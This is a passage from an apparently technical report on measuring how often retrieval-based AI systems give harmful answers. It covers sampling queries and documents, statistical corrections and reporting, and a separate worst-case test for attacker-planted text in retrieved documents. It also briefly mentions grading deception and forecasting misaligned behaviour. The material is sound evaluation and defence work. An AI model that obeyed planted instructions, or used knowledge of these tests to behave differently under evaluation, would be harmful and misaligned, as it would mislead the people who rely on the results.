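How well replay suits a retrieval system depends on when the search happens. If the retriever searches with the user's message alone, the developer can save the documents with each conversation and give the new model the same prompt, without simulating any tools. If the developer also changes the retriever or the store, the saved documents are out of date and the developer has to rerun each search. If the model writes its own searches, saved results are not enough, because the new model may search for something the old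 one never did.

OpenAI has published no results that check a forecast for a product that fetches a company's documents or worked examples for every query. The closest evidence comes from Nubank, a Brazilian bank, where a customer service AI agent looks up each customer's card and delivery details. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested the agent with simulated customers and tool replies instead of replayed conversations. For each of four released versions, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones on five measures, such as failure to reissue a card. The versions' overall scores in simulation correlated highly with their scores in real use.

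The correlation is based on only four versions, and the measures concern service quality, not refusal or harmful answers. Alcobaça and colleagues also note that simulated replies do not test the bank's actual systems. They use the method to screen out weak versions before a live trial, so it only needs to detect large differences. A developer needs much more accuracy to show that harmful answers stay below a fixed rate. For that purpose, the evidence supporting replay comes only from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where its typical error was 1.5-fold and its worst, for GPT-5.4, was 21-fold.

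## How to sample retrieved contexts and estimate risk from them

Replaying old conversations suits ordinary chat, where the conversation already contains most of the context. For a retrieval system, the evaluator also has to build the context by running test queries through the product's own retriever. The evaluator then gives the model the resulting prompts and counts the failures. Researchers have tried most of these steps, but in separate experiments with different aims.

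| Step | What researchers have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the queries | Williams and colleagues sampled real conversations at random | Weighting harmful requests to match a product's traffic |
| Freeze the store and retriever | Liu and colleagues retrieved each set of documents once and reused it | Freezing a company's whole document store |
| Run the real selection step | An and colleagues ran a standard retriever over Wikipedia | Running a product's own retriever, reranker and filters |
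| Save the exact prompt | Liu and colleagues kept fingerprints of prompts and raw outputs | – |
| Run each query with no context, its own and a swapped one | Indira Saravanan and Fraser did this with articles chosen in advance | Swapping contexts that a retriever chose |
| Test memories of several ages | Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested frozen copies of growing memories | Weighting the ages by real use |

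Of these researchers, only Williams and colleagues compared their estimates with behaviour after release. The other experiments show that a step is workable, but they don't show that it makes a forecast more accurate.

### Choosing the queries

The evaluator first has to choose whether to estimate the share of all messages that get a harmful answer or the share of harmful requests that get one. The first rate is usually far lower, because most users never ask for anything harmful. A random sample of real messages estimates this first rate but contains few failures. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies, so an evaluator would need more than 600,000 replies to find 100 cases.

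Tests of refusal therefore usually start from a list of harmful requests, and the mix of topics on the list affects the result. The full version of Indira Saravanan and Fraser's benchmark has 987 questions, of which 304 concern explosives, 135 cyberattacks and only 20 financial crimes. Their balanced version has at most 20 questions in each of 20 categories. Neither mix is likely to match the harmful requests that a bank's assistant receives. The evaluator can instead measure a rate for each category and weight it by real use:

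R = Σ w_k R_k

Here R_k is the rate of harmful answers in category k, and w_k is that category's share of the harmful requests in the product's logs. The list should also include harmless requests, some of which look dangerous, to measure over-refusal and check that the model can use the documents.

### Building and saving each context

Next, the evaluator copies the document store as it stands on a given date, along with everything that affects which documents are selected, including the search index, the versions of the retriever and reranker, the rule for splitting documents, the number of documents per query and any limits on what each user may see. Without this copy, an edit to a document halfway through the test could look like a difference between models.

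The model can change too, because companies often sell access under a name that later points to a newer version. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded the date and raw output of each run. They also stored a hash of each prompt, a short code that changes if any character does, so they could confirm that two conditions contained the same text in the same order. Document titles alone wouldn't show this, because a template may shorten or reorder passages.

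The evaluator can repeat the selection with copies of the store from different dates, customers or access levels to see how much the context matters. Liu and colleagues used ten sets of harmful answers. With only one, they could have reported a finance gap anywhere from 11 to 41 percentage points, depending on which set they used.

### The same query with three contexts

Each query then runs without documents, with its own documents and with documents that the retriever chose for another query. The swapped run separates the effect of a match between query and documents from the effect of having documents at all:

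R_own − R_none = (R_own − R_swap) + (R_swap − R_none)

The first bracket measures the effect of the match, because both runs use the same template and instruction. The second measures the effect of adding unmatched documents and their accompanying instruction.

In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the requested harmful information in 15.9% of cases without documents, 2.3% with random articles and 82.9% with the article that held the answer. Adding random articles thus lowered the rate by 13.6 points, and replacing them with the matching article raised it by 80.6, for a net increase of 67.0. Comparing only the results without documents and with the matching article would have understated the effect of matching the article to the request.

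Their random articles covered safe subjects. If the swapped documents come from another harmful request instead, the prompt still contains text about something dangerous, and the two brackets could look quite different. An evaluator can run both kinds of swap. For the harmful kind, the other request should come from a different category, because documents retrieved for one malware question may well answer another. The swapped documents should also be about as long as the originals, so that length doesn't explain the difference.

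### Memories of several ages

For an agent with an experience memory, the evaluator can save copies of the memory at several points in time and run the same queries on each copy without adding the queries to the memory, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did.

To combine the results into one estimate, the evaluator needs to know what share of tasks goes to agents of each age. Suppose the risk is 2% with an empty memory, 5% after a week and 8% after a month, and that agents of these ages handle 10%, 30% and 60% of tasks. The average risk is then 0.2 + 1.5 + 4.8 = 6.5%, more than three times what a test with an empty memory would show.

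The evaluator should grow several memories separately for each age, because two agents that do the same work can write different notes, and should treat each memory as a single unit in the analysis.

### Private logs and outside evaluators

The most realistic queries and documents are often private. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they excluded Temporary Chats and employees' conversations. Software removed account identifiers and identifiable information before the researchers used the data, and they reported only aggregate figures. They note that their rates best represent this filtered subset of use.

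Leaving queries out of a test can make the overall risk much less certain. If a test omits a share e of all queries, and nothing is known about them, the overall risk could lie anywhere between (1 − e)R_tested and (1 − e)R_tested + e, where R_tested is the risk measured on the other queries. With 20% of queries missing and a measured risk of 1%, the range is 0.8% to 20.8%. The top of that range is implausible, but only evidence about the missing queries can rule it out.

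Removing personal details also interferes with retrieval. A keyword search for a customer's name won't find the right file if software has replaced the name in either the query or the file. A company could avoid this by running the test inside the customer's own system and exporting only the counts of safe and harmful answers. Nobody outside could then check the prompts, so the customer would have to inspect a sample.

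Outside evaluators can start from public conversations such as WildChat, though with some loss of accuracy. They usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader recognise deception. Without that reasoning, the average error of Williams and colleagues' WildChat forecasts for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference was not statistically significant.

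An outsider with an ordinary customer account could test retrieval by uploading a collection of public documents and letting the product's real retriever search it. If each document contained a unique code, the outsider could check which documents reached the prompt by asking the assistant to repeat the codes it had received. The outsider wouldn't know how closely the collection resembled a real customer's, but could report a separate rate for each type of document, which a customer could then apply to its own collection.

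### Adjusting the estimate for a different store

An and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show how to make this adjustment. The overall rate of 9.15% combined 7.9% for document sets without a harmful answer and 31.5% for the 5.3% of sets with at least one. If 20% of the sets from a company's store contained a harmful answer, the estimate would be

0.80 × 7.9% + 0.20 × 31.5% = 12.6%

The company can find its own percentage by running the retriever and labeling the documents, which takes much less work than generating and judging thousands of answers.

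The calculation assumes that the two conditional rates, 7.9% and 31.5%, stay the same in the new store, but they might change. Most of the Wikipedia sets with harmful answers concerned malware, whereas a store full of chemistry manuals would supply harmful answers to different questions.

A set also counts as harmful whether it has one harmful paragraph or five. If harmful paragraphs occurred independently, about 2% of harmful sets would contain more than one when 5.3% of all sets are harmful, and about 9% would when 20% are. Harmful documents on the same subject probably turn up together, so the real increase could be larger. If extra harmful paragraphs make the model more likely to comply, the 12.6% figure is too low.

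The adjusted figure is also less precise because it gives more weight to the smaller group. About 296 questions came with a harmful answer, so the 31.5% has a margin of error of about 5 points. The margin for the overall rate grows from roughly 0.7 points at 9.15% to 1.2 points at 12.6%, which doesn't include any error from the assumption being wrong.

### How much information repeated contexts add

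If an evaluator runs 500 queries with ten contexts each, the 5,000 responses are not independent, because a model that firmly refuses a request with one set of documents will probably refuse it with the other nine. The within-query correlation, ρ, measures how alike the responses to one query are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different queries, and 1 if they are always the same.

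Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of contexts per query. With ten contexts and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 5,000 responses carry as much information as 5,000 / 5.5 ≈ 909 independent ones. For a failure rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 1.4 points instead of 0.6. The table shows other ways to spend the same 5,000 responses at the same correlation.

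| Queries | Contexts per query | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 1.5 | 3,333 |
| 500 | 10 | 5.5 | 909 |
| 100 | 50 | 25.5 | 196 |

Testing new queries therefore improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than testing old queries with new contexts. But the evaluator needs at least two contexts per query to estimate the correlation between results for the same query, and more to find queries that fail only in unusual contexts.

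The correlation between repeats differs between tasks. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question and varied more between questions on word problems about tables than on problems about whether an argument is valid. Repeats would therefore add less information on the table problems. Both sets tested ability, so an evaluator has to measure the correlation for refusals separately.

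NIST also distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The distinction also applies to contexts, because a result for 500 saved prompts may not hold for the prompts the product will build next month.

Even a small correlation between responses matters when many of them share a source, such as an agent's memory. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks on each of six agent memories, and the correlation between responses from the same memory is only 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 600 responses give about as much information as 101 independent ones.

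### Comparing conditions and calculating intervals

The three-context design lets the evaluator compare responses to the same query across contexts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, a model answers 200 both with and without documents, 50 only with them and 20 only without. Adding documents then raises the answer rate from 22% to 25%. If the two rates came from separate groups of 1,000 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be −0.7 to 6.7 points, which includes zero. The paired interval is narrower, at 1.4 to 4.6 points, because differences between easy and hard requests cancel out.

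When each query has several contexts, the evaluator can find the interval by resampling whole queries, a method called the cluster bootstrap. A program draws 500 queries at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the responses to each. It recalculates the rate, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling single responses would wrongly treat ten similar answers to one query as ten separate pieces of evidence.

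Contexts can also form clusters, for example when the same policy document appears in hundreds of prompts. Liu and colleagues therefore resampled both the questions and the sets of harmful answers 20,000 times. They first averaged repeated answers to the same question so that questions with more repeats didn't get more weight. Their 95% interval for the finance gap was 19.8 to 41.1 points. Treating all 1,280 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 26 to 34, about a third as wide.

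### When the test finds no failures

If n independent trials produce no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, but not that it is zero. This limit comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p, the true failure rate. For 300 independent trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%.

If none of 500 queries fails in any of its ten contexts, it would be wrong to use n = 5,000 and report a limit of 0.06%. The design effect can't correct n, because the within-query correlation can't be estimated when every response has the same outcome. Counting queries instead is safe and gives a limit of 3/500, or 0.6%. In Liu and colleagues' test of message roles, Grok gave no misaligned answers in some groups of 105, but each group used only 35 different questions. Counting questions raises the limit from 2.9%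 to 8.6%.

Finding a new kind of failure takes more data than ruling out a known one, because a single case is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With about 700,000 replies, they could expect to detect behaviours that occurred in at least about one in 35,000 replies, compared with one in 233,000 under the 3/n rule.

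### Sampling rare contexts more often

If a dangerous kind of context is rare, a random sample will contain too few examples to estimate its risk precisely. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing contexts into types, testing a set number of each, and weighting the results by how common each type is in real use. A random sample of 600 questions from An and colleagues would include only about 32 with a harmful answer in the documents, and the margin of error for that group would be about 16 points. Testing 300 questions of each type would reduce that margin to about 5 points.

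Oversampling doesn't always improve the overall estimate. In the same example, the margin for the overall rate would grow from about 2.3 to 2.9 points, because the common type produces most of the failures and would get fewer tests. Oversampling helps most when the rare type causes most of the failures.

Importance sampling is a more general method, in which the evaluator draws contexts from any convenient distribution S(c|q) and corrects each result with a weight:

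R ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ × P(cᵢ|qᵢ) / S(cᵢ|qᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if response i is harmful and 0 if not, and P(cᵢ|qᵢ) is the probability that the real system would build context cᵢ for query qᵢ.

Suppose a rare type of context occurs in 1% of real prompts, and an evaluator uses it in half of 1,000 tests. Each failure in a rare context gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each failure in an ordinary one gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the model fails in 150 of the 500 rare contexts and none of the ordinary ones, the estimated risk is 150 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.30%. One ordinary failure would raise it to 0.50%, the same increase as 99 more failures in rare contexts. Because a single failure can change the result, the evaluator should report how many failures received each weight.

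Both methods depend on knowing how common each type of context is. If the rare type actually occurs in 2% of prompts, the estimate of 0.30% should be 0.60%. Contexts that the evaluator never samples are a worse problem, because they add nothing to the estimate however dangerous they are.

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of oversampling as a future improvement to replay but have not tested it there. In their example, a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, so a random replay of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. They also warn that reweighting old conversations can't reveal a failure that only a new tool makes possible.

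### Testing planted text separately

Weighting doesn't work for planted text, because past logs don't show how often an attacker will plant it. The useful measure is the highest risk that an attacker with stated abilities can cause:

R_worst = max over attacks a in A of E_q[h(q, c_a)]

where A is the set of attacks available to that attacker and c_a is the context that results from attack a. If nine attacks never work and a tenth succeeds 60% of the time, the average success rate is 6%, but an attacker who finds the tenth will keep using it.

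The evaluator has to state what the attacker can do, such as adding one document without knowing which retriever the product uses. The evaluator should run the attacks through the real retriever, then run them again with the planted text placed directly in the prompt. The second run shows how much protection would remain if the retriever failed to exclude that text.

The attack that scores highest on one set of queries may have done so partly by luck, so the evaluator should measure it again on new queries. Even then, the result is only a lower limit on the worst case, because a real attacker may think of an attack that the evaluator did not.

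### What official guidance asks for

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code to help companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the chapter commit to match "the expected use context" of a model when they test it, for example with equivalent tool access and scaffolding (the software around a model). The context should reflect products that the company plans or is considering, as well as known uses of similar models. A developer that expects customers to connect its model to their files would struggle to meet this commitment with fixed prompts alone. The companies also commit to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and to test safeguards under attack,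 which supports a separate test for planted text.

The chapter also requires external validity, meaning that a test result is a suitable proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A company can show this by documenting how varied the test environment is and how it differs from real conditions. But the chapter doesn't specify how to sample documents or set a minimum number of contexts.

It also lists only weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as risks, so a company could follow it closely without measuring over-refusal or help with small frauds. It applies to companies that provide models, not to those that build an assistant on someone else's model, although the builders usually choose the documents.

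NIST's guidance is voluntary too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 on how to choose, run and report automated benchmarks, and acknowledged that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective. A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to what a retrieval system needs. It describes a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own goals and the real-world effects of its system. Its comment period closed in October 2026.

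Other guidance has gaps where retrieval matters most. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing and agent testing from its best-practice document, though it says that many of the practices also apply to agents. In a NIST report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say that best practices and validated methods for such monitoring are still at an early stage, so a company can't yet rely on an established standard for catching problems that its pre-release tests missed.

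### What a report should disclose

A reader who wants to apply a safety result to another product needs enough detail to see where the two differ. For a system that retrieves material for every query, that means:

- the source of the queries, the weight of each category and any traffic the test left out for privacy or technical reasons
- the date of the store, the versions of the model and retriever, the number of documents per query and the full template, including the system prompt
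- the failure rate and number of responses with no context, the query's own context and a swapped one, along with over-refusal and accuracy on harmless questions
- the rate for each type of context and how common that type is, so that readers can recalculate the average for their own store
- the number of separate queries, contexts per query and agent memories, and the method behind each confidence interval
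- the age of each memory and how the evaluator created it
- the judge's error rates in each condition
- the results for planted text, reported separately, with the attacker's assumed access and the attacks tried.

The report should also include a random sample of complete prompts and responses. Under the EU chapter, signatories give the EU's AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. For a retrieval system, five samples from each of the three context conditions would let a reader check whether the documents look like those in real use. If the documents are private, an independent reviewer could read them instead.

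The report should state which changes would make the result out of date. Signatories of the EU chapter commit to update their model reports when a model's use or its integration into other systems changes materially in a way that undermines their safety case. A new retriever, a template instruction to imitate past cases, or opening the store to customer uploads could each undermine it, even if the model stays the same.
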